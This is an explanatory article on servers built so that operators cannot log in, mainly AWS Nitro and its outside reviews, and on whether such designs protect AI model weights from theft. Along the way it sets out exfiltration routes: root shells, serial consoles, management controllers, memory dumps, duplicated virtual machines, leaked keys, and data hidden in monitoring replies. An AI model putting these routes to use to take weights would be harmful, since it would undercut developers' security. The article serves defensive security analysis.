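# Servers without operator logins, and whether they can protect AI model weights

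## What operators can do on a server, and what it means to remove their access

A server with no operator access is built so that the people who run it have no technical means of logging in or reading the protected data on it. An operator is a person, or software acting for one, who runs and repairs production servers, the machines that do live work for users. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes the hosts of its main rental service this way and also uses the phrase "zero operator access". Apple describes the servers behind its cloud AI features in much the same way. Both companies aim to protect customers' and users' data. Anyone who copies an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run the model. The same design might also protect those weights.

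Most servers work differently: their operators can log in. How much they can then do depends on how a server is put together.

### The ways in

A cloud server usually runs several operating systems at once. The physical machine and the software that controls it are called the host. AWS's *Traditional virtualization primer* explains that the host gives each customer's operating system, called the guest, a virtual machine. This is an imitation of a complete computer, with its own disk and network card. The program that creates and manages virtual machines is the hypervisor. A guest runs most of its instructions, such as adding two numbers, directly on the real processor. A few instructions, such as those that change the processor's control registers, could interfere with other guests. The processor redirects these to the hypervisor, which works out a permitted result and returns control to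 the guest.

A hypervisor can be fairly small, but virtual disks and network cards need much more software, which hosts have traditionally run inside a general-purpose operating system with special privileges. On the Xen hypervisor, this management system is called dom0. On early generations of EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, dom0 was a copy of Amazon's own Linux. Whoever controls dom0 controls the guests in practice. For example, Xen's standard tools include a command that writes a running guest's memory to a file.

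Operators normally work on a server through a shell, a program that runs the commands they type. SSH, an encrypted network protocol, lets them open a shell on a remote machine. The account they log in with determines what they can do in the shell. On Linux, the administrator's account is called root, and ordinary file permissions do not restrict it. Someone with root privilege can read other users' files, attach a debugger to a running program and copy its memory, install new software, and turn off the local logging that would record these actions. Interactive access means any live session in which the operator chooses the commands, whichever tool opens it.

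Operators can use a serial console when SSH fails because a machine cannot start or has lost its network. AWS's *EC2 Serial Console for instances* compares it to a keyboard and monitor plugged into the machine. The session survives a reboot and shows the start-up messages. The virtual machine needs no working network and, as AWS noted when it launched the feature, no SSH server, so deleting SSH from a machine does not end interactive access to it. The customer's network rules do not block the console either, according to AWS's *Configure access to the EC2 Serial Console*, because the connection runs outside the customer's virtual network.

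The baseboard management controller, a small extra computer inside the server, sits below all of this. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) describes it as a trusted component that works separately from the operating system and allows remote control even when the server is shut down. Administrators use it to manage large numbers of machines remotely, which could also make it attractive to attackers. NSA (2023) warned that attackers can use it to disable security features and alter data on attached disks. AI servers have these controllers too. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* names the company's DGX H100 as a system that relies on one. In a test on widely used controller firmware, NVIDIA's security researchers got from the controller to a shell on the host without any user's password.

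### Why staff keep these routes open

The usual reason for keeping operator access is outages. When Facebook's services went down on 4 October 2021, its engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network, and the loss of DNS (the system that turns names into network addresses) had broken many of their diagnostic tools. The out-of-band network, a separate one kept for emergencies, was also down. Facebook sent engineers to the buildings to debug and restart the systems by hand, which took extra time because the company had made the buildings and hardware hard to tamper with (Facebook, 2021). Operators who have been through such an outage will understandably want more ways into a server.

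However, every such route works equally well when nothing is broken. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's account of its AI servers, says that administrators of ordinary cloud AI services use SSH in severe incidents, and that limits on a shell are very hard to enforce while someone is using it. An engineer backing up a failing server may accidentally copy users' data. Criminals target administrators' passwords because those passwords give access to the same shell.

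In *Zero Touch Prod*, Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), both then engineers at Google, roughly estimate how the risk of a major outage there grows with the number of operators. A healthy on-call rotation takes 14 people, so a hundred services need 1,400. If each person has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.999¹⁴, or just under 1.4%, for one team, and 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 75%, for all 1,400 people. The 0.1% is illustrative and the calculation treats people's mistakes as independent, but the risk from stolen passwords and bribed staff also grows with the number of people who have access. Czapiński and Wolafka also estimated that replacing unchecked manual work with automation and software-checked commands would have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages within the scheme's scope.

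### Why encryption does not settle the matter for weights

A company can encrypt a model's weights on disk and as they cross the network, but present methods don't let it keep them encrypted while the model runs. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude developer Anthropic, explains that inference (running a trained model to answer a request) consists largely of multiplying inputs by weights, which requires the actual values. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, is not yet fast enough at this scale. In ordinary serving, readable weights therefore stay in the memory of the processor or the accelerator (the GPU or similar chip that does the arithmetic) for as long as the server is answering requests, and root access to that server provides a way to reach them.

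Users' prompts and the model's replies are also there in readable form, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting that data and protecting the weights as independent aims that need separate designs. A service can spread its users' requests over thousands of servers, so that a thief on one machine sees only a small share of them, but every server, or small group of servers, that runs the model holds a complete copy of the weights.

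A complete copy is also quick to move. Mistral Large 4, from the French developer Mistral, makes a convenient example because its size is public: Mistral (2026) gives 1.05 trillion parameters in total. (Mistral publishes the weights too, so nobody needs to steal these.) At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter the file is about 1.05 terabytes:

1.05 × 10¹² parameters × 8 bits = 8.4 × 10¹² bits

8.4 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 84 seconds

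The second line assumes a link of 100 gigabits per second that carries nothing else, runs at full speed and loses nothing to protocol overhead, a server that can read out 12.5 gigabytes every second, and no firewall or rate limit that slows outgoing traffic. These assumptions all favour the thief. The 8-bit figure is realistic, since Mistral distributes the model's 675-billion-parameter predecessor in an 8-bit format that fits on a single server with eight accelerators. At 16 bits per parameter, the copy would take 168 seconds. Over a link of one gigabit per second, the 8-bit version would take two hours and twenty minutes, still less than a working shift. A thief who wants a working model needs all the parameters, even though Mistral Large 4 uses only 52 billion of them at a time.

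### A definition

AWS says its Nitro System, the hardware and software under its newer EC2 hosts, has no mechanism for any person or system to log in to those hosts, read the memory of customers' virtual machines, or read customers' data on encrypted storage. AWS operators with the highest privileges do maintenance through an administrative API, a fixed list of commands that the server accepts in place of a shell, and none of these commands gives them customer data. Apple's requirements for its own servers add that there must be no way to widen privileged access while the machine is running, for instance by loading more software.

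Together these give a usable test. A server has no operator access, for a given group of operators and a given body of data, if the following hold whenever the data is readable on it:

1. No operator in the group can open an interactive session on the server.
2. No command open to the group returns the data, or moves it to a place where one of them can read it.
3. No operator in the group can change either of those facts while the data is there.

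AWS's claim covers only AWS's own operators. A customer who rents a virtual machine can normally log in to it, and so can the customer's administrators. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* treats shutting these people out as an additional job for the customer. If a model owner rents servers, a design that excludes every employee of the cloud provider may therefore leave the model owner's own staff with the same access as before.

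The definition is also narrower than most of what companies call strict access control. AWS lists several weaker measures alongside zero operator access, and each would affect the 84-second copy differently. Under least privilege, each engineer has only the access that the job requires, so fewer engineers can make the copy, but those few still can. With time-limited approval, a colleague may have to agree first and the engineer's credentials expire, but one hour is long enough to make the copy 42 times. If the company records sessions, its security team will learn who made the copy, but a real-time alert will prevent it only if someone cuts the connection within 84 seconds. A promise not to look, such as the commitments in AWS's customer agreement and service terms, gives the customer a legal claim, but the engineer's commands still work.

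The weaker measures are still useful. AWS uses them together with the stronger one, and they cover systems where operators need some access. But they all govern how operators use an ability they still have. The only evidence cited so far that a particular server lacks that ability is the companies' own descriptions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that restrictions on operator access can be hard for outsiders to verify.

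### Three cases

The first case is a server whose shell is present but disabled by a setting. The EC2 serial console works this way from the customer's side. It is off by default, and an administrator on the customer's staff can grant access to it for the whole account. Such a server fails the third condition, because anyone who can change the setting is only one step away from access. It would pass if changing the setting meant restarting the machine into different software, with the protected data gone and no way for the new software to get it back. Apple goes further and leaves the remote shell and debugging tools out of the software altogether. AWS similarly advises customers who want to exclude their own staff to remove all interactive access from the machine image, the master copy from which each virtual machine starts.

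A shell that two people must approve also fails the first condition. Two colleagues who agree, or one attacker with two stolen accounts, get the same open-ended session that one person could get before. Czapiński and Wolafka proposed a better scheme at Google, in which an engineer sends a specific command to an intermediary program, called a proxy, which runs it after a second person has reviewed it. The reviewer can see what the command will do, whereas someone approving a shell can't see what it will be used for. If every available command were harmless to the protected data, this would amount to an administrative API that requires a second person's approval. Even then, the scheme wouldn't remove operator access, because engineers can request temporary membership of the groups that have direct access if the proxy breaks. Such an emergency route around the normal restrictions is called break-glass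 access.

In the last case, the server has no shell and accepts only a fixed list of authenticated and logged commands, one of which returns a memory dump for fault-finding. Although nobody logs in, the server fails the second condition because the dump contains the weights. A server can also fail this condition through commands that people don't think of as reading data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that cloud operators who cannot connect to a virtual machine may still have administrative interfaces that duplicate it or change its security policy. If an operator has root on the host where the duplicate runs, they can read the weights from it, as they could from a dump.

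Logs and performance figures are harder to judge, since operators need some of them and any of them might contain sensitive data. A faulty log that leaks a kilobyte per second would expose a user's prompt within seconds, but would take about 33 years to leak 1.05 terabytes of weights. However, the decryption key for the weights may be only 32 bytes long, so a very small leak is enough if an attacker can get the encrypted file some other way.

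### Checking what a machine runs

Leaving the shell out of a server's software protects nothing if an operator can start the server with different software. Several mechanisms address this problem, and designs for no operator access rely on most of them.

Secure boot blocks unapproved software at start-up. Each program in the start-up sequence checks the digital signature on the next one and runs it only if the signature is valid. Whoever holds the signing key therefore decides what can run.

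Measured boot records which software a machine starts so that people can check later, but it doesn't block unapproved software. Before each program starts, the machine computes a hash of it (a short fingerprint that changes if the program changes) and stores the hash in protected hardware, often a chip called a Trusted Platform Module.

Both chains start from a root of trust, the hardware component whose correctness every later check relies on and which nothing else in the machine checks. According to AWS (2026) slides, the Nitro System's root of trust is a dedicated security chip, while Apple uses its custom-built server hardware. NSA's warning about management controllers applies here because an attacker who takes over the controller on an ordinary server may be able to turn off secure boot and the Trusted Platform Module.

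Attestation lets someone outside the machine check the measurements. The hardware signs a statement of which software has started, using a private key that should never leave the hardware. The recipient then compares the statement with the values they expect. If the key leaks, an attacker can forge the statement.

Confidential computing protects data while it is being processed. The hardware isolates a program or a whole virtual machine, normally encrypts its memory, disables debugging inside it and attests to what it runs. The aim is to prevent even the host's operating system from reading the contents. The usual threat model assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the isolated area, including a root shell on the host, so a server can in principle use confidential computing and still give operators access. AWS uses the term more broadly and counts its exclusion of AWS operators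 as a form of confidential computing. This isolation could help protect weights because the model owner can withhold the decryption key until an attestation matches an approved value. Someone with a root shell on the host should then be able to read only ciphertext, provided the isolation covers the accelerator as well as the main processor.

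## How the AWS Nitro System runs hosts that nobody can log in to

AWS removed the root shell from its hosts instead of trying to protect data from it. On early EC2 hosts, the shell was in dom0, which supplied customers' virtual disks and network cards. AWS couldn't delete dom0 without replacing these functions, so it moved them one at a time onto separate hardware.

AWS dates the start of this work to 2012. According to AWS's *The Nitro System journey*, the C5 instance type of 2017 was the first to need no dom0. (An instance is a machine, usually virtual, that a customer rents on EC2.) AWS (2024) writes in its white paper on the design that every instance type launched since the start of 2018 runs on Nitro. AWS also uses Nitro hardware to keep some older instance types running past the usual life of their original servers.

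### Separate hardware for the host's work

The main board of a Nitro server holds the processors and memory on which customers' instances run. One or more Nitro Cards connect to it over PCIe, the standard internal link for expansion cards. Each card is a small computer with firmware written by AWS and a chip designed by Annapurna Labs, which Amazon bought in 2015. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the cards handle everything that involves the outside world, including network traffic, disk traffic and the interfaces through which EC2 manages the machine. The cards normally share a case and a power supply with the main board, but they run their own software and communicate with each other over a private network.

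One kind of card connects instances to the customer's virtual network. Another connects them to EBS, AWS's service for disks accessed over the network, and a third handles disks inside the server. All three encrypt data in dedicated circuits. A card can also appear to the main board as many separate devices, so each virtual machine gets one of its own and exchanges data with it directly.

The Nitro Controller is the card that manages the rest of the server, including the firmware of the other parts. It is also the only way into the server from the control plane, the group of AWS services that pass on requests such as launching or stopping an instance. Each service can call only the commands it needs.

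AWS names the Controller as the hardware root of trust for the whole server. According to the white paper, the Nitro Security Chip extends the Controller's checks to the main board. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, describes the chip as the root of trust instead, but only in one line on a slide, and the white paper's account is fuller.

The Security Chip sits on the main board and intercepts every operation on the board's permanent storage, including its firmware. This matters most for bare-metal instances, where the customer rents the whole server and no hypervisor separates the customer's software from the hardware. Without the chip, a customer might rewrite the firmware, and the changes could remain when the next customer uses the server. If the server has a baseboard management controller, the component that the NSA warned about, the chip also sits between it and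 the main processors so that AWS can firewall the link. The management controller connects to the cards' private network and cannot start until the Nitro Controller has checked its firmware.

That leaves little for the hypervisor to do. It divides processors and memory among the virtual machines, assigns each one its slices of the cards and any GPUs, recovers from hardware errors, and starts and stops virtual machines on the Controller's instructions. AWS developed it from KVM, Linux's hypervisor, but left out the network stack, general-purpose file systems, drivers for peripheral devices, and any shell or other interactive mode. An operator therefore has nowhere on a Nitro host to type a command such as Xen's memory dump. Liguori adds in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that the host has no equivalent of a root user.

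A bug could still let an attacker run code inside the hypervisor. AWS acknowledges this but argues that the attacker would find no shell, file system or standard tools there, and no access to EC2's network, which would make the attack harder to extend. However, the hypervisor controls the memory of the virtual machines it runs, so a serious enough bug could expose the weights in an instance without anyone logging in. AWS's recent response to this risk is the Nitro Isolation Engine, a component with machine-checked proofs that it isolates virtual machines from one another.

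### From power-on to a running instance

When a Nitro server powers on, the Security Chip holds the main processors and the management controller in reset, so they can't run anything while the Nitro Controller starts.

The Nitro Controller starts up from code in its boot ROM, which is part of the chip from manufacture. This code measures and verifies the early firmware in the Controller's flash memory, and further checks follow. The Controller also has a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which holds keys that it can use only if the checks find no changes. Those keys unlock others, which decrypt the data the Controller needs for the next stage of start-up. If the checks find a change, the data stays encrypted and the server goes out of service before it can host a customer. AWS keeps the firmware for the whole server on an encrypted drive attached to the Controller. The TPM and secure boot together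 protect the drive's key, so someone who stole only the drive should get only encrypted data.

Nothing earlier in the chain can check the ROM code, and a mistake in it is hard to fix once the chip is made. AWS therefore used both ordinary testing and formal methods, which prove mathematically what a program can do.

Once its own software is running, the Controller checks the rest of the system's firmware, including the main board's start-up firmware (the BIOS) and the management controller's firmware. It then signals the Security Chip to release the main processors, which start from the firmware just checked. The Controller emulates an ordinary solid-state boot drive that contains a signed copy of the hypervisor. The drive is read-only, so software on the main board can't alter the copy from which it started.

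Once loaded, the hypervisor waits for a command. When a customer requests an instance, the control plane sends an authenticated command to the Controller, which passes a start command to the hypervisor over PCIe. The hypervisor sets aside processors and memory and attaches the virtual machine's slices of the cards, and then the customer's operating system boots. On a bare-metal instance, the customer's system runs directly on the processors, without a hypervisor. The server usually repeats its boot process and checks for each bare-metal launch, and AWS warns that the instance may take 20 minutes or more to become reachable.

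AWS can also replace a host's entire hypervisor while customers' instances keep running, and it can update each card separately with signed software packages. Security fixes reach hosts quickly because AWS does not have to wait for customers to shut down their instances. But the hypervisor can also change while an instance has readable weights in memory. Whether operators can loosen the restrictions at that point depends on who can get an update signed and released.

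Liguori says that hosts run only tested and signed software, which reaches them through an authorised deployment service, and that no AWS employee can put code on a host directly. If that is right, a malicious AWS employee would have to get a harmful change through the release process. Such a change could in principle add a command that reads memory, so the claim that nobody can log in depends on how well AWS controls its releases.

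### Hosts that answer but never call

An ordinary server opens network connections all day to send logs, report its health and fetch updates. Malicious software can easily hide its own connections among these when it sends out stolen data. For Nitro's management traffic, AWS's *Passive communications design* specifies that no component opens an outbound connection during production operation.

The hypervisor waits for commands from the Controller on a private PCIe channel. It has no networking software, so it cannot contact the network. The Controller waits for commands from the control plane on an encrypted network channel. Each performs the command it receives and returns a result, and both ends reject messages with invalid parameters. A bare-metal instance has no hypervisor, so the Controller manages the main board through the management controller and the Security Chip.

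Collecting metrics and logs does not require anyone to log in to the host. The control plane polls the Controller at intervals to collect the figures on processor use, data transfer and disk activity that customers can follow in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service. It collects the logs of administrative commands in the same way.

The Nitro Controller normally makes no outbound connections to the control plane, so a single attempt means a firmware bug or a compromise. On an ordinary server, a security team has to pick out the suspicious connection among thousands of legitimate ones. An attempt by the hypervisor to contact a card without being asked also means a bug or a compromise. AWS says that in either case EC2 will act to prevent harm and alert its operators. An attacker who broke out of a customer's instance would have to avoid detection at the boundary between the main board and the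 cards, and again between the cards and the wider network.

The alarm would be less useful against a patient attacker who took over the Controller, waited for the next poll and hid stolen data in the reply. The validity checks would limit how much data fits in the reply, which would help protect the weights because they are such a large file, but would do much less to protect a short decryption key.

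The rule also doesn't restrict the customer's own traffic, which the cards carry all the time. A program inside an instance can open any connection that the customer's network rules allow, so passive communication would not slow the 84-second copy of a model's weights if the thief were logged in to the instance itself.

### One maintenance task, from token to log entry

AWS's operators still have to act on hosts occasionally. *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of a report by Redford and Kuan (2023), describes how operators do this. AWS had engaged the reviewers' employer, the security consultancy NCC Group, to assess the design. Redford and Kuan relied on interviews and AWS's documents and did not test the design.

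An AWS operator who wants to reset an unresponsive host first needs to get a bearer token from a separate service. A bearer token works for whoever holds it. The service creates the token from the operator's identity and rights, which set which commands a group of operators can run, and on which groups of servers. The rights also cap how many servers an operator can affect in a given period. The token works only on the servers the service issued it for, and it soon expires. According to Redford and Kuan, it lasts long enough for operators to keep working through a short failure of the token service, but not long enough to be much use to someone who misuses it.

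An operator who wanted wider rights would have to change the token service's configuration. AWS keeps that configuration with the service's code, and changes to either go through the same peer review.

The operator's request then travels to the host over an encrypted connection. AWS checks identity and permission several times along the way, and the host makes its own check before it acts. AWS says it has proved that the code that interprets these messages on the Controller has no memory-safety errors, which can let an attacker take over a program by sending it a malformed message. If the request passes, the Controller carries out the reset and returns a result. The operator never gets a prompt for entering other commands.

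AWS records the request in a dedicated log, and would have done so even if the host had refused it. It monitors the log continuously for suspicious requests and unusual patterns. The engineering team that develops Nitro owns the log, so the log is probably a better check on the administrators who use the commands than on the developers who write them. However, Redford and Kuan mention several layers of access control around it.

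None of the available commands reads or reveals customers' content, moves it to a place where someone could read it, or weakens its protection. Redford and Kuan also list what the design is meant to prevent:

- running commands or code of the operator's own choosing
- giving a particular instance a special patch or software version
- moving data or memory to another instance or environment
- doing anything without a record of it
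- using an emergency procedure to get around the protections

The ban on moving memory is meant to prevent access to weights through a duplicated virtual machine, a risk that Pattern Labs and Anthropic pointed out. The ban on special versions also matters, because a modified hypervisor on one customer's host would be much harder to notice than the same change across all of EC2.

An AWS operator can still cause damage through these commands, but according to Redford and Kuan, AWS chose a design in which a malicious operator has about the same effect as a minor hardware failure. A model owner might lose some servers for a while, up to the operator's cap, but the weights would stay secret. The design is less convenient for AWS, which can't debug some rare faults on the servers where they happen.

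### Where the encryption keys are readable

Suppose that a model owner keeps its weights on an encrypted EBS volume and attaches the volume to a running instance. The volume has a data key, which encrypts its contents. EBS stores only an encrypted copy of the data key. The master key that can decrypt this copy exists only inside AWS's Key Management Service (KMS). AWS's *Putting the pieces together* traces what happens next:

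1. The customer asks EC2 to attach the volume, and EC2 checks that the customer has permission.
2. EBS sends KMS the encrypted data key together with a public key that identifies the host.
3. KMS decrypts the data key, provided that the customer who made the request also has the right to decrypt with that master key. Nitro has no standing permission of its own and can use the master key only after a recent authorisation by the customer.
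4. KMS encrypts the data key again with the host's public key and sends it over a connection that is itself encrypted.
5. The Nitro Card in that host, which alone has the matching private key, decrypts the data key and keeps it in volatile memory while the volume is attached and in use.

The data key is readable inside KMS while KMS decrypts and re-encrypts it, and afterwards only in the memory of a single card. An AWS operator who intercepted the re-encrypted key on its way to the card would need the card's private key to read it. AWS says that neither its operators nor customers' code on the main processors can access the keys on the cards. The same applies to the keys for disks inside the server and for the customer's network traffic.

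The card decrypts each block of the weights as the instance reads it, so readable weights end up in the instance's memory, where the model needs them. Volume encryption no longer protects them there, but AWS's operators can't read them because they have no shell and no command that returns memory. A customer can also encrypt files within the instance's operating system so that even the card handles only ciphertext, but the weights in memory are still readable. EBS also lets customers choose unencrypted volumes, as Redford and Kuan note.

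### The promise in the contract

For the first years after the 2017 launch, AWS's standard terms did not contain the Nitro restrictions. In May 2023, AWS announced that it had added them to its Service Terms, which apply to every customer (AWS, 2023). The clause remains in the version of 11 May 2026. It says there are "no technical means or APIs available to AWS personnel" to read, copy, extract or modify a customer's content on a Nitro instance or on an encrypted EBS volume attached to one. AWS also commits to authenticating, authorising and logging every use of the administrative commands.

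This promise goes further than most because it covers what AWS's staff are able to do. If a command for reading memory existed, AWS would apparently be in breach even if nobody had used it. AWS's general privacy statement rules out remote access by staff to customers' data, even for maintenance, but it is weaker because it allows exceptions, which the Nitro clause does not.

The clause's wording does not cover weights in another AWS storage service or on an unencrypted volume. Elsewhere in the terms, AWS excludes resource names, tags and access rules from its definition of customers' content, so the clause would not protect an unreleased model's name in a tag. Commitments that depend on AWS's control of physical security also do not apply to Outposts, the AWS servers that customers install in their own buildings.

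### Whom the design does not exclude

Liguori says the aim is to keep every person and service at AWS away from data in use on an instance. AWS says customers get this protection on every Nitro instance without changing their code. It doesn't keep out the customer's own administrators, who can still log in to the instance. The Nitro Cards provide the serial port for the emergency console these administrators use.

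Liguori treats excluding these people as an extra layer of protection. For this, AWS offers Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated environments that a customer can create within an instance. NitroTPM, a virtual security chip, can also help by attesting to the software that an instance has started. Both require work from the customer. If an AI company rents Nitro hosts and does none of this work, one of its own engineers with root access to an instance could send the weights out through the Nitro Card like any other traffic.

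## What outside reviews and formal proofs say about the AWS design

Most of the evidence about Nitro so far has come from AWS. Like AWS's operators, outsiders can't log in to a Nitro host to check it, but they can question the engineers who built it and look for flaws in the design, as NCC Group did in 2023. Since then, NCC has reviewed a second AWS service, and AWS has produced a mathematical proof about part of its newest hypervisor.

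### The 2023 design review

AWS hired NCC in the last quarter of 2022, and NCC did the work in the first quarter of 2023. Redford and Kuan dated their report 11 April, and Redford published it on NCC's website on 3 May as *Public Report* (Redford, 2023). Redford and Kuan examined the administrative commands, how AWS develops and releases them, and what the operators who use them can do. They also considered other AWS staff, including Nitro's developers and the managers who assign permissions, and looked for a second route to the hosts but found none.

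AWS asked them to assess seven claims:

| AWS's claim | What Redford and Kuan found in the design |
|---|---|
| 1. No AWS employee can log in to a host. | There is no shell or equivalent, no way to switch one on and no exception for special cases. |
| 2. No administrative command can reach customers' content on a host. | The commands have no such function. |
| 3. No employee can reach content on instance storage or encrypted EBS volumes. | The commands can't read it or create conditions in which someone could. |
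| 4. No employee can reach encrypted data on the network. | Staff can't get the keys or turn the encryption off. |
| 5. Administrative commands always require authentication and authorisation. | Short-lived tokens work only on named servers, and quotas limit misuse. |
| 6. AWS always logs access to the commands. | The log records every request at once, including those that a host refuses. |
| 7. Hosts run only tested, signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can put code on them directly. | Neither an operator nor a Nitro developer has a way to slip in unauthorised functions. |

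Redford and Kuan concluded that the design fully supports all seven claims. Liguori quotes the English wording, in which NCC "found no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise" AWS's claims, "as a matter of design".

Claims 1, 2 and 7 matter most for weights in an instance's memory, and they correspond closely to the three conditions for no operator access. AWS's English version of claim 3 covers only storage.

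Redford and Kuan support claim 7 partly by pointing out that each Nitro component gets an identity for either production or non-production use, and that its controls prevent anyone from moving it between the two. Without those controls, an insider might be able to put a test card with debugging features into a live server. They also argue that AWS would gain nothing from giving its staff access to customers' data and would lose a great deal if they used it. This argument is fair for AWS as a company, but much weaker for a single engineer whom a foreign intelligence service has bribed or threatened.

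Redford and Kuan relied mostly on interviews with several of AWS's "Distinguished Engineers", a senior technical rank, including Nitro's lead developer. AWS also shared screens with them and let them read detailed internal documents on an AWS system. They took no copies of the documents, ran no practical tests, and did not examine in detail how AWS had implemented any component.

They also left several parts of the system out of scope:

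- the hypervisor, the firmware and the software on the Nitro Cards
- the cards themselves
- the EC2 control plane in general
- the data centres and their physical security

The assessment included secure boot and how the cards work together, but not resistance to physical attack. Redford and Kuan write that such questions were out of scope or belonged to other projects, so AWS may have further reviews it has not published.

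The only test results Redford and Kuan mention are AWS's own. AWS regularly tests its monitoring of the administrative commands and its staff's response to alarms, and Redford and Kuan report that internal red teams (employees who play the attacker) have shown that both work. These results are useful evidence for claim 6, but they don't establish whether a host has a hidden shell.

### What a design review can refute

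The review could have found against AWS. Claim 2 would have failed if the internal documents had described a command that returns a memory dump, claim 1 if they had described an emergency procedure for installing a debugging shell, and claim 7 if they had described a developer's right to release code without anyone else's involvement. Redford and Kuan say they would have rated a claim as unsupported if the design itself missed the security goal.

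The review makes it fairly unlikely that AWS had an ordinary, documented way into its hosts in early 2023. Operators can't use a tool that nobody has told them about, so an official back door would be hard to hide from reviewers who read the detailed documentation and interview several senior engineers. The review is much weaker evidence against a secret back door. Redford and Kuan state that they can't vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or for whether the implementation matches the design, and their findings apply only to the system as it stood during the review.

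The code can contain mistakes even when the design is correct. Suppose the reset command should return only a short status message, but a programming error adds a few kilobytes of leftover memory to the reply. A design review would miss this error, but someone testing the implementation might well find it by sending unusual requests to a real host and inspecting the replies.

Tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. A single 64-bit number in a request can take 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, values. At a million tests per second, trying them all would take around 585,000 years. A formal proof can cover every value at once because it uses a mathematical model of the code. But it establishes only the specified properties, and it holds for the real machine only if the model is accurate.

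AWS tends to blur these differences. Liguori writes that NCC "affirmed our claims", and Saidi says in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that third parties such as NCC have "independently validated our approach". On a slide about independent validation, Wilson calls claims without assurance "veneer security" and then lists four kinds of support. Three of them are AWS's own white papers and service terms. The fourth is the NCC review, which involved no testing.

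### The review of Amazon EKS

AWS hired NCC again in the second quarter of 2025, this time to review Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS). Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. Its control plane decides which machine runs each program and stores the cluster's settings. The programs run on machines called worker nodes. With EKS, AWS operates the control plane for the customer.

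If a model owner used EKS to manage its inference fleet, the weights would be in the memory of the worker nodes. The control plane can start new programs on those nodes, and its database, etcd, can hold passwords and keys, so an AWS operator with a shell on the control plane might be able to reach the weights indirectly.

Natesan and Leadbeater (2025) assessed how the design keeps AWS employees away from customers' content, and NCC Group announced the result on 12 November in its *Public Report* (2025). According to AWS's *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service gets independent affirmation of its zero operator access*, the assessment considered eight claims. Several repeat the Nitro claims for the Kubernetes control plane: that its machines allow no interactive access, provide no technical means of reading content, and run only software from a trusted release pipeline.

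Other claims go further than the 2023 list. AWS says that several people must review and approve every change to the administrative commands, and that none of its staff can get the readable keys for the etcd database. Customers who turn on audit logs can see everything AWS staff do through the cluster's API endpoint, the address at which the control plane accepts commands, but they have to trust AWS's software to write the log correctly.

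AWS quotes NCC's statement that it "found no architectural gaps that would directly compromise the security claims asserted by AWS". The word "directly" may mean that NCC did not rule out gaps that would compromise those claims indirectly. That word does not appear in the 2023 finding as Liguori quotes it.

The EKS control plane runs only on Nitro instances, so its protection depends on Nitro's. The new review extends the argument to another layer of software but adds little evidence about the hosts underneath. It also doesn't establish who can log in to the worker nodes. Customers are responsible for securing the configuration of those nodes, except in Auto Mode and Fargate, where AWS manages the nodes.

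### A smaller component to trust

NCC's review excluded the hypervisor, so it could not have found coding errors there. AWS built the Nitro Isolation Engine to deal with that risk and announced it in December 2025. It became generally available in June 2026 on servers with Graviton5, Amazon's latest general-purpose processor (InfoQ, 2026). The first two instance types to use it are M9g and M9gd.

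Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains the design using the idea of a separation kernel, which the computer scientist John Rushby named in 1981. A separation kernel is a small program that keeps compartments of a computer apart and leaves all other decisions to software with fewer privileges. On a Graviton5 host, the Nitro Hypervisor still controls when to create or move virtual machines and how to share out resources, but it can no longer access a virtual machine's memory or processor registers directly. It has to send requests to the Isolation Engine, which checks each one before acting on it.

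Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, adds that the engine sits beneath the hypervisor and controls the stage-two translation tables. The processor uses these tables to translate the addresses each virtual machine uses into locations in physical memory, so the engine determines which memory each machine can reach.

This arrangement protects the weights from neighbouring customers, and the engine should also block access to the guest's memory if an attacker takes over the hypervisor or a dishonest AWS developer adds a memory-dump command to it. The developer would have to change the engine as well, and reviewers are more likely to notice a suspicious change in a small, single-purpose program.

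### How the proof works

AWS wrote the engine in a restricted subset of the programming language Rust, leaving out features that are difficult to reason about. Its engineers then described the intended behaviour in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. Their models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and 330,000 by June 2026. Amazon Science compares this in scale to seL4, the first project to show that a realistic operating-system kernel could be verified.

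The engineers write a contract for each operation. Its precondition describes what must be true before the operation, and its postcondition describes what must be true afterwards. In one of Amazon Science's examples, a virtual processor tries to switch itself on. It must already be running to make the request, so the contract requires the engine to return the error "AlreadyOn" and leave everything else unchanged.

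To prove that the code meets its contract, the engineers work backwards from the required result to calculate the weakest precondition, which is the least restrictive starting condition that guarantees that result. For the expression x + y, the weakest precondition is that the sum fits in the space that will hold it. They then prove that the contract's precondition implies the weakest precondition. The proof also shows that the operation always finishes, never accesses memory invalidly and never crashes.

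These results alone don't show that a guest's data stays secret, since code can follow its contract perfectly while the contract allows a leak. For secrecy, AWS proves a version of a property called noninterference. Write s ~ t when an observer can't tell two states of the machine, s and t, apart. If an operation turns s into s′ and t into t′, then:

s ~ t implies s′ ~ t′

Suppose two machines each have a public register containing 0. One machine's private register contains 0 and the other's contains 1. An observer who sees only the public registers can't tell the machines apart. Now both run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private register contains 1. The public registers then differ, so the observer learns the private values, and the program fails the test.

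For model weights, the two states could be copies of a host that differ only in the private memory of one guest. If every operation keeps them indistinguishable to the observer, so does any sequence of operations. An attacker who combined permitted requests in an unexpected order would therefore still learn nothing about that memory.

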